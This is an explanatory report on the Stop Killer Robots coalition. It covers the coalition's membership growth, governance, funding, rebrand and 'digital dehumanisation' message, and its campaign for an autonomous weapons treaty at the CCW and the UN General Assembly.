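# Stop Killer Robots: the coalition's growth, message, strategy and results

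## Who belongs to Stop Killer Robots, and how did it grow?

Stop Killer Robots is an international coalition of non-governmental organisations (NGOs) that wants a treaty to prohibit and regulate autonomous weapons systems. Once activated, these weapons select targets and apply force to them based on sensor data, without a further human decision. A remotely piloted drone doesn't count as one if its operator chooses what it strikes. The coalition calls for meaningful human control, which means that people must understand and predict how a weapon will use force, and be able to intervene.

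Governments have discussed these weapons mainly in Geneva, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty with 128 states parties. The convention deals with particular weapons in separate protocols, such as the 1995 protocol that bans blinding lasers. Talks on autonomous weapons began there in May 2014, and a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) has held them since 2017. In 2023 the states parties told the group to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument", according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), a page by the coalition's research team. Under the CCW's consensus rule, any state party can block a decision by objecting to it. In the latest example, Russia blocked formal negotiations in November 2026, and the talks are to continue until 2028, according to Stanciuc's *You cannot hold a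 machine accountable* (2026).

### From seven organisations to 301

Seven NGOs agreed to campaign together at a meeting in New York on 19 October 2012, and launched the coalition in London on 23 April 2013 as the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. The founders were Human Rights Watch, the British weapons-policy group Article 36, the Dutch peace organisation IKV Pax Christi (now PAX), Mines Action Canada, the Nobel Women's Initiative, the Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs, and the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), which four academics had set up in 2009. The campaign's *Urgent Action Needed to Ban Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2013) set out its demand at the time, a pre-emptive ban on developing, producing or using such weapons.

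Several of these people had campaigned against landmines and cluster munitions, and they planned to use the same method again. On the eve of the launch, Steve Goose of Human Rights Watch told a conference of NGOs that this meant recruiting a wide coalition to lead the campaign, gathering a core group of sympathetic governments, and working with the Red Cross and UN agencies (Wareham, 2013, *Report of the NGO Conference on the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots*).

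The coalition seems to have had roughly two dozen member organisations at its launch. Late in 2013 it had 48 in 23 countries, and the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Our first year of campaigning* described this as double the number at the launch. About 30 NGOs sent people to the London conference, but some had come only to find out more, so attendance doesn't show how many were members.

By the campaign's own count, membership grew slowly over the next few years. The campaign had more than 55 member organisations in over two dozen countries in November 2015 (Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, 2015) and 76 in 32 countries in August 2018 (Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, 2018), only 28 more organisations than at the end of 2013. Growth then accelerated, reaching 112 organisations in 55 countries by June 2019 (Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, 2019). That November, the campaign told the CCW's annual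 meeting that it had more than 130 in 60 countries (Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, 2019). Its *About us* page listed 140 in 61 countries at about the end of the year.

The coalition added some 64 organisations in about sixteen months, more than twice as many as in the five years before. In 2018, the campaign had started giving small grants to its members and had hired Isabelle Jones, who worked from Mines Action Canada's office in Ottawa. Her job came to be expanding the network and supporting it with money and materials. The grants and paid outreach probably helped, given the timing, but nobody seems to have tested whether they caused the increase.

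Growth since then has been steadier. Stop Killer Robots' *Annual Report 2023* (2024) reports 253 members in 70 countries for the reporting year that ended in March 2024. Its *Annual Report 2024* gives 274 members in 71 countries a year later, and its *Annual Report 2025* gives 301 in 76 countries at the end of December 2025. For the period since, the coalition's *About Us* page gives only round numbers, more than 300 organisations in more than 75 countries. A 2026 press release from the coalition still used an older total, "270+ NGOs".

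Between the end of 2019 and the end of 2025, the number of member organisations more than doubled, while the number of countries with a member rose by only a quarter. So most of the new groups are in countries where the campaign already had a member.

### What a member is

In 2013 the coalition was open to NGOs, community groups and professional associations that supported the call for a ban and were willing to act on it. The terms set no minimum size. The coalition has since moved from demanding a complete ban to seeking a treaty that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate others, so an organisation that joins today presumably supports a slightly different goal from the founders'.

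Stop Killer Robots counts each member organisation once, whatever its size. The Avaaz Foundation, an online campaigning organisation that joined in the year to March 2025, has nearly 69 million members, and Amnesty International has more than seven million. A hackerspace in Stockholm counts the same as either, as does the Norwegian Peace Council, an umbrella for 19 peace organisations; both are on the coalition's published member list. The list has separate entries for Human Rights Watch in France and in Japan, and for the German and Kenyan sections of the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom (WILPF). Besides NGOs, the coalition includes academic partners, such as Harvard Law School's human rights clinic and an institute at Universitas Gadjah Mada in Indonesia.

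The total is therefore a poor measure of public support, because people who signed an Avaaz petition about something else did not join a campaign against autonomous weapons by doing so. It also does not show how much each member does from year to year. It is a fair measure of reach, in the modest sense of how many countries have an organised group that the campaign can find and that is willing to write to a foreign ministry or talk to a member of parliament.

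The coalition's members come from many countries. When it had just over 250 members, its list had sections for about twenty European countries, at least eighteen African ones and ten in Latin America, as well as others including Georgia, Kazakhstan, Nepal, South Korea and New Zealand. The Nigerian section was long and consisted mostly of women's, youth and environmental groups. Landmine groups appeared throughout the list, including the Afghan Landmine Survivors' Organization and the Azerbaijan Campaign to Ban Landmines. Technology and civil-liberties groups had also joined, such as the Slovenian Artificial Intelligence Society and the Irish Council for Civil Liberties. The 2013 launch statement had named the United States, China, Israel, Russia and the United Kingdom as countries moving towards full combat autonomy, and the list had sections for at least the United States, Russia and the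 United Kingdom.

### Who runs it

A steering committee of member organisations makes the main decisions. It oversees membership, small grants, finances and staff, and guides policy and strategy. The first committee had nine members: the seven founders, the Association for Aid and Relief Japan, and WILPF. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Steering Committee members* (2018) lists eleven as of October 2018. By the 2023 reporting year there were nine again. Compared with the first committee, Amnesty International and SEHLAC, a Latin American network on human security, had joined, and the Nobel Women's Initiative and Pugwash had left.

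Two of the committee's nine members changed again in 2024, as a comparison of the 2023 report with Stop Killer Robots' *Steering Committee* page shows. The Japanese association and WILPF left. Their replacements were the Cultural Youth Movement Education Foundation, which has a presence in nearly 90 Nigerian universities and colleges, and Protection, a disarmament group based in Egypt and France. Neither the 2013 nor the 2023 committee had included an African organisation, although African groups made up a good part of the membership.

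The committee has since grown to twelve. Stop Killer Robots sought three volunteers in a notice titled *Join our Steering Committee*, and the current list has three additions: Norwegian People's Aid, the Buddhist organisation Soka Gakkai International, and Privacy International, which investigates government surveillance. Five of the seven founders still have seats. The committee's terms of reference cover how it chooses members and reaches decisions, but the campaign provides them only on request, so a visitor to its website cannot tell how much say an ordinary member has.

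Day-to-day leadership has changed hands more often. Human Rights Watch coordinated the campaign from 2012 to 2021, for most of that time through Mary Wareham, the advocacy director of its arms division. Richard Moyes of Article 36 was later coordinator until January 2024. For the next year the steering committee coordinated the staff itself. In the summer of 2024 it advertised for an executive director who would report directly to the committee. The job description listed raising resources first among the "main deliverables" (Stop Killer Robots, 2024). Nicole van Rooijen started in January 2025, after more than a decade at the International Committee of the Red Cross, most recently as its head of protection for Asia and the Pacific.

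Until 2025 the campaign did not operate as an independent legal body. Mines Action Canada, a member organisation in Ottawa, was its fiscal and legal sponsor, and received the grants, kept the books and handled staff matters. Human Rights Watch sponsored a separate programme for charitable gifts. Stop Killer Robots incorporated as a Swiss association in 2023, but the association was dormant throughout 2024, with no money or staff. The campaign began to operate through it in August 2025. Its secretariat is in Geneva, where the CCW meets and where the campaigns against landmines and nuclear weapons also have offices.

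### Where the money comes from

Mines Action Canada, which hosted Stop Killer Robots under the old arrangement, reports in its *Biennial Report* that it spent $1,961,894 on the campaign in its 2024 accounts and $1,834,096 in its 2025 accounts (presumably Canadian dollars, though the accounts do not name the currency). In both years this was close to three quarters of its total spending. The campaign had become much larger than the rest of the organization's work, which is one practical reason for a separation.

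The Swiss association's first accounts, in the *Annual Report 2025*, cover only August to December of that year.

| August to December 2025 | Swiss francs |
|---|---:|
| Donations received | 720,939 |
| Grants received | 477,813 |
| Financial income and sales | 17,433 |
| Media and communications | −110,662 |
| Staff | −105,738 |
| National programme support | −68,351 |
| Research and monitoring | −52,877 |
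| All other spending | −143,795 |
| Surplus | 734,763 |

The association thus spent about 40 per cent of its income. The surplus is not good evidence of wealth, because a new body needs money in the bank before it can take on salaries and programmes, and funders may have paid in these five months for later work. The small sums spent on UN meetings (18,542 francs for the General Assembly's disarmament committee in New York and 3,223 for the CCW's annual meeting) are no guide to spending in a normal year either.

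The more serious problem is the campaign's dependence on one funding channel. In each of its last three annual reports, Stop Killer Robots attributed most of its funding to the Swiss Philanthropy Foundation, without giving the exact share. The foundation is an umbrella body in Geneva through which other donors give, so naming it does not identify the original donors. A private Japanese donor, United Peace International, also paid for outreach in the years to March 2024 and March 2025. The campaign said its priority for 2025 was to find more donors and secure multi-year funding. Its current list of funders includes the City and the Canton of Geneva alongside the foundation, and in late 2025 it opened a Substack newsletter with a donation button. Van Rooijen still listed broader "donor engagement" as a task for 2026.

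### Small grants and a pledge for parliamentarians

The campaign passes some of its money on to members through its Small Grants Programme, which pays them to lobby and hold events in their own countries, where they know the officials and the language. In the year to March 2025, two rounds of grants totalled US$232,280. They funded national work in 26 countries, regional projects in areas such as Latin America and the Pacific, and three thematic projects, including one on disability and help for victims. The year before, grants totalled $224,900 and the programme covered 28 countries. It has reached 59 countries since 2018. The grants are small. Even if all the 2024–25 money had gone to national projects, it would have averaged less than $9,000 a country.

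The work of TEDIC, a digital-rights organisation in Asunción, Paraguay, is one example of what this pays for. On Human Rights Day in 2024, TEDIC held an event on killer robots and "digital dehumanisation", the campaign's term for reducing people to data that is then used to make harmful decisions. In 2025 it turned its office into a temporary museum on artificial intelligence, which offered documentaries, podcasts and debates on automated violence and drew more than 200 people. TEDIC wanted the activities to influence Paraguay's national position and its parliament, and Stop Killer Robots credited them with one more signature on its Parliamentary Pledge. One signature is a small result for a whole exhibition, but the event also brought the subject to people who would never read a CCW document.

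The pledge commits members of parliament to urge their own government to negotiate new international law on autonomous weapons. It binds no government, but it gives campaigners a named legislator they can follow up with. By March 2025, 132 parliamentarians in 17 countries had signed. Another count, for the calendar year 2025, lists 41 signatures from eight countries, including Brazil, Chile and Sierra Leone. The two periods overlap by three months, so the figures can't be added together.

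World BEYOND War, an anti-war network with chapters in several African countries, also collected signatures. With a small grant, its organisers approached parliamentarians in Senegal, the Gambia, Togo and Nigeria. The first African signatures date from 2024, and by March 2025 two of the four countries, the Gambia and Nigeria, had signatories. In May 2025 the network's Gambian and Cameroonian chapters followed up with a Youth Peace Forum on Killer Robots in Fajara, the Gambia, for students, activists, journalists and parliamentarians.

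The coalition has done other regional work through members that have their own contacts. In 2025, the Colombian campaign against landmines ran a four-hour seminar in Bogotá with SEHLAC and the Organization of American States for members of Congress and their staff. It covered the laws of war, the technology and possible legislation for Colombia, with speakers from the Red Cross and the foreign ministry.

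### Young people outside the member organisations

Students who belong to no NGO cannot join the coalition as members, but they can join its Youth Network, which is open to students, volunteers and young professionals under 30 who have no tie to a member organisation. The network had 67 members in March 2024, 154 in 50 countries a year later, and 210 in 53 countries at the end of 2025, or about four per country. The coalition's total of 301 organisations does not include these individuals.

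The network's members mostly write and speak. In 2025 they sent a submission to the UN Secretary-General's report on military artificial intelligence, presented a poster at a conference of the UN's disarmament research institute, and wrote 14 blog posts for UN Disarmament Week and International Youth Day. Stop Killer Robots, Soka Gakkai International and Mines Action Canada also sponsored ten youth delegates, from countries including Argentina, Ghana, Hungary and Pakistan, to attend Austria's conference on autonomous weapons in Vienna in April 2024. The delegates spoke at a side event and delivered a statement on the coalition's behalf. Several had come through Mines Action Canada's training programme for landmine campaigners, another case of the older movement supplying people to the newer one.

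The Future 2045 art contest was meant to reach a wider public, in keeping with a rebrand aimed at a younger audience. The campaign opened it on the International Day of Peace in September 2024 and invited young people to submit visual, audio or written work on autonomous weapons and the need to regulate them. Giulianna Mangiamarchi, aged 19, won the visual category with *Fading*. The campaign planned to show the winning works on its channels during 2025 to reach people who had not yet heard of the issue.

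## Why did the campaign change its image and speak of "digital dehumanisation"?

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots launched a new brand, website and video in October 2021, according to its *Annual Report 2021* (2024), and has since mostly called itself Stop Killer Robots. In its case study *Stop Killer Robots* (n.d.), Fat Beehive, the agency that designed the new look, judged the old brand dated, with a "dystopian feel" aimed only at young men such as gamers. The campaign wanted to appeal to Gen Z and millennials, roughly people born since 1980.

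Fat Beehive studied companies that were doing well with younger people, such as the clothes-resale app Depop and the oat-milk maker Oatly. It also imagined who might visit the new website, including young activists from other progressive causes and tech workers looking for a campaign on the ethical use of AI. The new logo is a circle that works as a full stop and hints at the peace symbol. Two typefaces represent a human voice and a robot voice. The slogan, "Less autonomy. More humanity.", still heads Stop Killer Robots' homepage. Agencies write case studies to win clients, so Fat Beehive had little reason to praise the old design in its own. The case study gives no figures on whether younger people took more interest afterwards.

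The old name remained in some use after the rebrand. The campaign used it in the governance section of that same annual report and still uses it on the web page for Stop Killer Robots' *Annual Reports*. Human Rights Watch (2022) was using it seven months after the rebrand. Cole, Donaldson and colleagues (2022) wrote to the British government on behalf of the "UK Campaign to Stop Killer Robots".

### A game and a film

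Escape the Scan, an Instagram and Facebook filter that the campaign made with Amnesty International, challenged players to move out of a killer robot's scan before time ran out. Players who failed could try again. In a one-page brief, Stop Killer Robots (2021) called the filter "a bit of fun" with a serious point, since a person targeted by a real autonomous weapon would probably not escape. The filter imitated facial recognition and movement sensors, according to Amnesty International UK's *Killer robots*, and shoppers at Westfield Stratford City in east London could try a large version for two weeks. The campaign's annual report dates the launch to October 2021, but the announcement from Amnesty International Ireland (2021) is dated 2 November, a month before talks in Geneva on whether to start negotiating a treaty.

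The filter was linked to a petition for new international law, which collected 17,000 signatures in four weeks and had a little over 20,000 by about March 2022. That is a small number for a joint action with an organisation as large as Amnesty. The dystopian tone remained. Amnesty promised "a terrifying glimpse" of the future, and its adviser Verity Coyle spoke of a "nightmare scenario".

The film *Immoral Code* took a quieter approach. The campaign commissioned the 23-minute documentary from the director Matthew Harmer and the London agency Nice and Serious. It opened in London on 19 May 2022 and went online five days later, according to Soka Gakkai International's *Launch of Immoral Code, a New Documentary by Stop Killer Robots* (2022). Between interviews with experts, members of the public, some with a friend or relative, sit at a computer and answer increasingly difficult moral questions.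 The questions proceed a little like an algorithm following a decision tree, and the film shows people hesitating and explaining themselves.

In its review of *Immoral Code* (2022), the film website Short of the Week praised these scenes for showing why the choices are difficult rather than lecturing, as most campaign films do. It disclosed that one of its writers had helped to develop the film. In the interviews, the international lawyer Thompson Chengeta argues that machines can never understand the value of a human life. The campaign has continued to use the film with diplomats and the public, and screened it in New York in May 2025 before UN consultations on autonomous weapons.

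### What the term means

The campaign was talking about digital dehumanisation before it had its new logo. One of the earliest uses of the term is in *Digital Dehumanisation*, an essay from early 2021 by Isabelle Jones, the campaign's outreach manager. Jones placed autonomous weapons at the far end of a range of automation that also included smart houses, facial recognition and predictive policing. She wrote that killer robots would process people rather than see them. In 2022, Stop Killer Robots launched a separate Digital Dehumanisation campaign, according to its *Our Top 5 moments of 2022*. It included video interviews, a comic strip about privacy in the home and a conversation with a synthetic actor in which an AI generated both the questions and the answers.

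Stop Killer Robots' *Autonomous weapons and digital dehumanisation* (2022), an explainer by Catherine Connolly of its research team, gives the fullest definition of the term. Connolly uses it for any process that turns people into data and then relies on that data to treat them in ways that "negatively affect their lives". Connolly argues that the process takes away people's dignity and removes or replaces human responsibility. The resulting damage is called "automated harm". Connolly's examples range from an algorithm that marks students unfairly, through refused loans and wrongly stopped welfare payments, to false arrests after a facial recognition match. Autonomous weapons are at the severe end because they can kill. Connolly concedes that automated decisions based on personal data are "not always problematic".

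The moral argument is older than the term "digital dehumanisation". In 2012 Peter Asaro, now the coalition's vice-chair, wrote that morality, dignity, justice and law all forbid letting an automated system decide to take a human life. Kahn (2022) quotes the passage as a clear statement of what he calls "Prohibitionism", and sees much in its favour before sketching an alternative. The newer term connects Asaro's claim to things most people have already experienced, such as a credit check.

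### From a sensor reading to a treaty

Suppose an army sends up a drone with a heat sensor and a camera to patrol a valley for an hour. Before the launch, someone loads a target profile, a general description of what to attack, such as a warm object about the size of a person moving at walking pace. The sensor picks up a man on a path. The software receives his temperature, size and speed as numbers and compares them with the profile. If they match, the drone fires without needing anyone's approval; otherwise it flies on. The commander chose the valley, the hour and the profile, but not this man, and may not know that he exists.

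A farmer and a soldier could produce the same sensor data. A better sensor might prevent some mistakes, for instance by detecting a rifle, but the campaign also objects when the drone identifies its target correctly. Its research team, Automated Decision Research, argues in *Targeting people and digital dehumanisation* (2023) that the dehumanisation is "inherent" in such systems, and that states should therefore prohibit any that use sensors to target people directly.

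Stop Killer Robots currently asks for two prohibitions. One covers autonomous weapons that people cannot meaningfully control, for example because nobody can limit where or for how long they operate, or because the type of target could change during a mission without human approval. The other covers systems that would target people, "even when used with human control". All other autonomous weapons, presumably including ships' guns that shoot down incoming missiles, would stay legal under rules to keep them within meaningful human control. Diplomats call this combination of bans and rules a two-tier approach. The campaign's *Submission on Autonomous Weapon Systems to the United Nations Secretary General* (2024) argued that states now broadly understand that effective regulation needs both.

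The campaign's demand used to be simpler. In October 2019, Stop Killer Robots (2019) told the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee that it was "working to preemptively ban fully autonomous weapons". A month later it published *Key Elements of a Treaty on Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2019), which still used the phrase "fully autonomous weapons" but called for a treaty that would preserve meaningful human control over the use of force. That paper sorted the components of such control into three categories, as Stop Killer Robots (2020) explained in a follow-up. In another short paper, *Policy Brief for CCW meeting on lethal autonomous weapons systems, 2-6 November*, apparently from 2020, the campaign asked governments whether some systems were unacceptable in themselves and how people could keep control of the rest. The two-tier approach was already present in these two questions.

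By early 2021 Jones was describing a ban on systems that target people as one of three "pillars" of a treaty. That May, the International Committee of the Red Cross also called for new binding rules, including a ban on using autonomous weapons against people. In November, the campaign set out the full proposal in a guide for policymakers, *Stopping Killer Robots* (2021).

The new demand is narrower than the old one because it lets states keep some autonomous weapons, but wider because it would outlaw a weapon that targeted people even if humans closely supervised it. The campaign now sometimes uses "fully autonomous weapons" to mean only the uncontrollable group. The word "pre-emptive" had also become hard to defend. Connolly's explainer mentions two loitering munitions (drones that circle until they find something to attack) as already in use: the Turkish Kargu-2, reported in Libya, and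 the Russian KUB-BLA, reported in Ukraine.

### Why the message changed when it did

The campaign's 2021 papers give some idea of why its message changed. Early that year, Jones complained that diplomacy had stopped because of the pandemic and a lack of political will, and she expected 2021 and 2022 to be "years of transition". The campaign also hosted a forum of disarmament groups for what it called "intersectional, equitable, and anti-racist learning" (intersectionality is the idea that disadvantages linked to traits such as race, gender and disability combine). It read out a joint statement on race and intersectionality at the UN.

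The people running the campaign were changing too. In March 2021 Human Rights Watch handed over coordination, and the staff took on more of the leadership under the guidance of Article 36, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Annual Report 2020* (2022). The new brand, with its younger audience, followed seven months later. Documents are better evidence of when the message changed than of which of these causes mattered most.

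The new message kept Asaro's older argument about dignity and added concerns about data and discrimination. In the 2021 guide, the campaign objects that systems targeting people would "undermine human dignity, converting people into data", and warns that the data sets could be biased and the algorithms prejudiced.

### Does the idea hold up?

Anti-personnel mines are an obvious difficulty for this argument. A mine explodes when it detects the weight of a foot, and Connolly's explainer lists weight and pressure sensors among those an autonomous weapon might use. Automated Decision Research's 2023 brief quotes Elizabeth Minor of Article 36, who calls autonomous weapons "qualitatively different" because they sense and process individuals as patterns of data. That distinguishes them more clearly from rifles than from mines. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* claims more modestly that some autonomous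 weapons have existed for years, but that their types, duration and area of operation have been limited. On this view, much of the difference is one of degree. Campaigners can also reply that most countries have banned anti-personnel mines, which makes them a precedent. But campaigners won that ban without needing a theory about data, mainly by pointing to the civilians whom mines kill and maim.

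Soldiers also kill by category. Someone who fires at a distant uniform usually knows nothing else about the person wearing it. Connolly answers that humans, unlike machines, can doubt and question themselves. A soldier may notice that the enemy is wounded or trying to surrender, and hold fire. The scholars Neil Renic and Elke Schwarz go further and argue that automated killing dehumanises both the people who carry it out and their victims. They compare it with past systematic killing, including the Nazis' classification of human beings, according to a summary by Intimacies of Remote Warfare, a research project at Utrecht University. The comparison is a serious warning against treating killing as routine processing, but it also slightly weakens the campaign's argument, because those earlier killers were human and still treated their victims as a category.

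The line between targeting people and targeting things is also awkward. If the drone in the valley looks for trucks, its software never processes the driver as a human being, but the driver still dies. That weapon could be legal under the campaign's policy, with rules on where and for how long it operates. There are practical reasons for this, as military vehicles are easier to recognise than fighters and fewer civilians are likely to be inside them. These reasons concern mistakes and civilian deaths, though, and the idea of digital dehumanisation adds little to them.

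The idea may also be too broad for a campaign about weapons. A bank that uses accurate data to reject a loan application has reduced a person to data and harmed them, which seems to meet the definition even if the decision was fair. Human Rights Watch (2023) suggested that the concept could apply to self-driving cars and medical diagnoses. A concept that covers all of this is of very little use to a diplomat writing a weapons treaty. The campaign seems aware of the problem. On its page explaining the technology, it insists on separating what is an autonomous weapon from what isn't, because this "allows us to lobby effectively".

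Allies see the term's breadth as an advantage. Awais and Surana, in *Identity 2.0 on Digital Dehumanisation*, argue that it helps people who campaign on surveillance or workers' rights find their way to the killer robots issue. They also think killer robots, which unsettle people immediately, are a "useful gateway" to talking about facial recognition, which many find less alarming. SGI (2023) liked that the term made the subject a present concern, when it could easily sound like an abstract problem for the future. These are good reasons to use the term with the public, and the treaty proposals keep their narrower definition of a weapon. Some confusion remains, however. Lushenko (2025), in *Dehumanization and Public Support for Emerging Technologies on the Battlefield*, described the campaign as warning about "remote platforms", a class that includes drones with human operators, which the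 campaign does not ask states to ban.

Lushenko's main point is that researchers had not tested whether new weapons dehumanise their targets and so make the public more willing to support force. He and his co-authors had run a survey experiment with Americans and were repeating it with Israelis, but had no results to report. In their earlier studies, changing a target's skin color, location or sex had little effect on support for US drone strikes. Support was highest among people who learned none of these details, which is consistent with the idea that people approve of killing more readily when they know less about the victim. Opinion surveys cannot settle the separate question of whether a weapon violates someone's dignity by treating them as a data pattern.

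Solovyeva and Hynek (2023) criticise the campaign's tone, arguing in *When stigmatization does not work* that the campaign "over-securitised" autonomous weapons. To securitise something is to present it as a threat grave enough to call for exceptional measures. They first submitted the article a month after the rebrand, so their criticism probably applies best to the older message. The newer message's examples, such as exam grades and loan decisions, are much less apocalyptic.

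### From weapons to a "pipeline of harm"

Until 2025 the campaign worked only on autonomous weapons. That year it expanded its mandate to AI-enabled targeting, decision-support systems and, more generally, "the automation of harm by armed actors", as executive director Nicole van Rooijen announced in the campaign's 2025 annual report. A decision-support system is software that proposes or ranks targets for a human who formally decides. The treaty on autonomous weapons remains the main aim and comes first in the new mission statement, which also includes support for "legal and other norms" that counter digital dehumanisation and reduce automated harm.

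Van Rooijen calls one part of the new work the "pipeline of harm". It begins when someone collects personal data without informed consent. Others then misuse the data for control and feed it into algorithms that can eventually select people as targets. Autonomous weapons are only the last stage. The campaign doesn't claim expertise in every stage, but van Rooijen wants to connect debates about civilian and military AI that usually happen separately. It has also begun to approach investors, who may be funding technology at several stages.

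Recent wars help explain the decision. In October 2025 the campaign told the General Assembly's disarmament committee that armed forces were already using decision-support systems in Gaza, Iraq, Syria, Ukraine and Yemen, and that some of these systems had contributed to "immense harm" (Stop Killer Robots' *80th session of the United Nations General Assembly, First Committee* (2025)). On its new Substack it published an interview about Lavender and Habsora, two systems that Israel has reportedly used in Gaza.

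A treaty limited to autonomous weapons would not cover most such software, because a person still approves the attack. That person may have only seconds to look at a name on a screen, and the software has reduced the target to data just as the drone in the valley did. The campaign objects to digital dehumanisation, so it could hardly ignore this software. But it has now taken on a second, less clearly defined problem before winning the treaty it was set up to get.

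## Why has it sought treaty talks outside the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons?

The campaign has sought treaty talks outside the CCW because a few military powers there can block what most other states want. At the convention's Sixth Review Conference, in December 2021, the Non-Aligned Movement, speaking for more than 100 states, called a binding instrument an "urgent need", but Israel, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States opposed one. The conference agreed only to "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures", as Human Rights Watch's *An Agenda for Action* (2022) recounts.

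The consensus rule gives every state a veto, but Human Rights Watch argues that powerful states can usually use it without hesitation, while a small state that does so may alienate allies it needs.

The veto covers procedure as well as substance. In March 2022 Russia refused to adopt the agenda of the expert talks, saying sanctions kept its delegates from travelling to Geneva. The dispute took up two of the five days, and the group met informally behind closed doors for the other three. In July Russia and India tried to stop NGOs from commenting on a draft report. In November civil society had to leave an informal session at Russia's insistence, according to Stop Killer Robots' *The story so far*. Such restrictions matter a good deal to a coalition of NGOs, which has no vote and depends on access to the meetings.

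By then the campaign had been threatening for some time to seek a treaty elsewhere. In June 2019 it warned diplomats that if they would not negotiate one at the CCW, willing states would "move down another path" with it. That November it asked for negotiations "here at the CCW or elsewhere" (Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, 2019). After the 2021 conference the campaign accused a minority of holding the majority "hostage", and its member Amnesty International UK published a call for committed states to lead "an external process".

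### How earlier treaties got round the veto

The two main routes outside the convention are negotiations run by willing states and negotiations ordered by the UN General Assembly, which decides by vote. In a 2022 report, Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic studied three treaties negotiated in these ways after a consensus body had failed.

The first precedent was the landmine ban. In 1995–96, CCW talks produced only a complicated protocol on mines that fell well short of a ban. In October 1996, 75 states met in Ottawa, where Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, challenged them to return and sign a treaty by the end of 1997. They adopted one in Oslo in September 1997. Norway did much the same for cluster munitions, announcing its own process on the last day of the CCW's unsuccessful 2006 Review Conference. In February 2007, 46 states endorsed the aim, and 107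 adopted the treaty in May 2008.

States negotiated the nuclear ban treaty without a consensus rule. In 2016, 123 states voted in the General Assembly to convene a negotiating conference, which adopted the treaty in July 2017 with one vote against and one abstention. Under a consensus rule, the one state that voted against the treaty could have blocked it.

Human Rights Watch concluded that all three processes had a common purpose, voting, a deadline and wide participation. The common purpose mattered a great deal. To negotiate fully on mines or cluster munitions, a state first had to endorse a declaration in favour of a treaty. States that disagreed could stay away or, in the case of mines, attend as observers. The rules allowed decisions by a two-thirds majority, but neither negotiation held such a vote. The possibility of one was apparently enough to make states compromise, although the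 absence of most of the strongest opponents must have helped.

### Regional meetings and the General Assembly

In October 2022, the Austrian diplomat Alexander Kmentt delivered a joint statement on autonomous weapons at the General Assembly on behalf of 70 states. A series of regional meetings followed. In February 2023, Costa Rica hosted governments from Latin America and the Caribbean, and 33 states issued the Belén Communiqué, which called for urgent negotiation of a binding instrument. The campaign held its own conference in San José around the same time, with 68 members from 29 countries.

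The CCW experts ended their May 2023 session with a report that Stop Killer Robots called "hollow". The campaign then urged states to use "multilateral structures that are capable of moving forward". In September Caribbean states met in Port of Spain and adopted a declaration close to the campaign's two-tier proposal, including a prohibition on systems that target people. The Philippines hosted a meeting for the Indo-Pacific that December.

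Two more conferences followed in April 2024. Sierra Leone hosted the first African one in Freetown, where West African states called for new binding rules. Less than two weeks later, Austria brought 144 states and nearly 1,000 delegates to Vienna. The campaign helped organise a civil society forum there, alongside PAX and the Austrian Red Cross, to press for negotiations. The Austrian chair's closing summary of the conference affirmed a commitment to new law. Unlike the declarations that began the landmine and cluster munition processes, it did not commit the states present to a negotiating timetable.

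Meanwhile the General Assembly had begun to pass resolutions. Member states vote on each one twice, once in the First Committee, which deals with disarmament, and again in the full Assembly. The table lists votes for, votes against and abstentions, in that order.

| Year | First Committee | Full Assembly | Main step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164–5–8 | 152–4–11 (resolution 78/241) | Secretary-General to gather views in a report |
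| 2024 | 161–3–13 | 166–3–15 (resolution 79/62) | Consultations in New York |
| 2025 | 156–5–8 | 164–6–7 (resolution 80/57) | CCW to complete its elements, with a view to negotiations |

In autumn 2026 the First Committee voted again, and Stop Killer Robots announced the result in *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

The fall from 164 votes to 152 in late 2023 came mostly from lower turnout, as ten fewer states voted in the full Assembly. These majorities do not necessarily show support for a treaty, because states were voting for a report or a meeting. In the First Committee in 2023, the five votes against came from Belarus, India, Mali, Niger and Russia, while China, Israel and Türkiye were among those abstaining, according to CADE's *UN First Committee adopts draft resolution on lethal autonomous weapons*. The United States neither voted against nor abstained, although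 it had opposed a binding protocol two years earlier.

The campaign had hoped for much more from the 2024 resolution. That August it described the Assembly as the place to negotiate because nearly all states are members. In November Stop Killer Robots (2024) complained to the CCW's annual meeting that a few states had made the resolution less ambitious and so kept formal work on an instrument within the CCW. The resolution still led to two days of informal consultations in New York, on 12 and 13 May 2025. All UN members could attend, including those outside the CCW, and 96 states took part.

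The campaign used a side event at the meeting, held with Amnesty, Human Rights Watch and the Red Cross, to discuss autonomous weapons as a human rights problem. The CCW seldom discusses them this way because it is a convention on the laws of war. Human Rights Watch (2025) reported that many of the states present called for a treaty and most wanted a strict prohibition on unpredictable systems. But the consultations could not start negotiations, and that year's resolution returned the question to the talks in Geneva.

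### The campaign never left Geneva

The campaign kept lobbying at the CCW throughout. From 2024 the Dutch chair of the expert group circulated a "rolling text", an evolving draft of elements for a possible instrument. In September 2025 Brazil told the group on behalf of 42 states that they were "ready to move ahead towards negotiations" on the basis of that text. The statement had the support of 44 states when Brazil submitted it as a working paper in November, and Automated Decision Research counted 46 by the end of the year. The CCW's annual meeting that November lasted 31 minutes and skipped the general debate, according to Reaching Critical Will, WILPF's disarmament programme.

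Support grew much faster in 2026. A statement by the African Group helped to add 26 countries in March, and by early September the total was 76, including 70 parties to the CCW, a majority of its members. The total is a better measure of readiness than the General Assembly votes, because these states had accepted a particular draft as a starting point. But it isn't quite the same as support for a binding treaty. The campaign counts 130 states in favour of one, while some of the 76 had not explicitly backed a legal instrument.

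Human Rights Watch had also changed course. In 2022 it judged the CCW "incapable of producing a credible outcome", but in January Human Rights Watch (2026) asked the same states to adopt a negotiating mandate at their November conference. The two positions can be reconciled, because there was now a draft, which a majority soon supported. All three earlier treaties had also followed a visible failure in a consensus body, so even an unsuccessful attempt might help willing states justify moving talks elsewhere.

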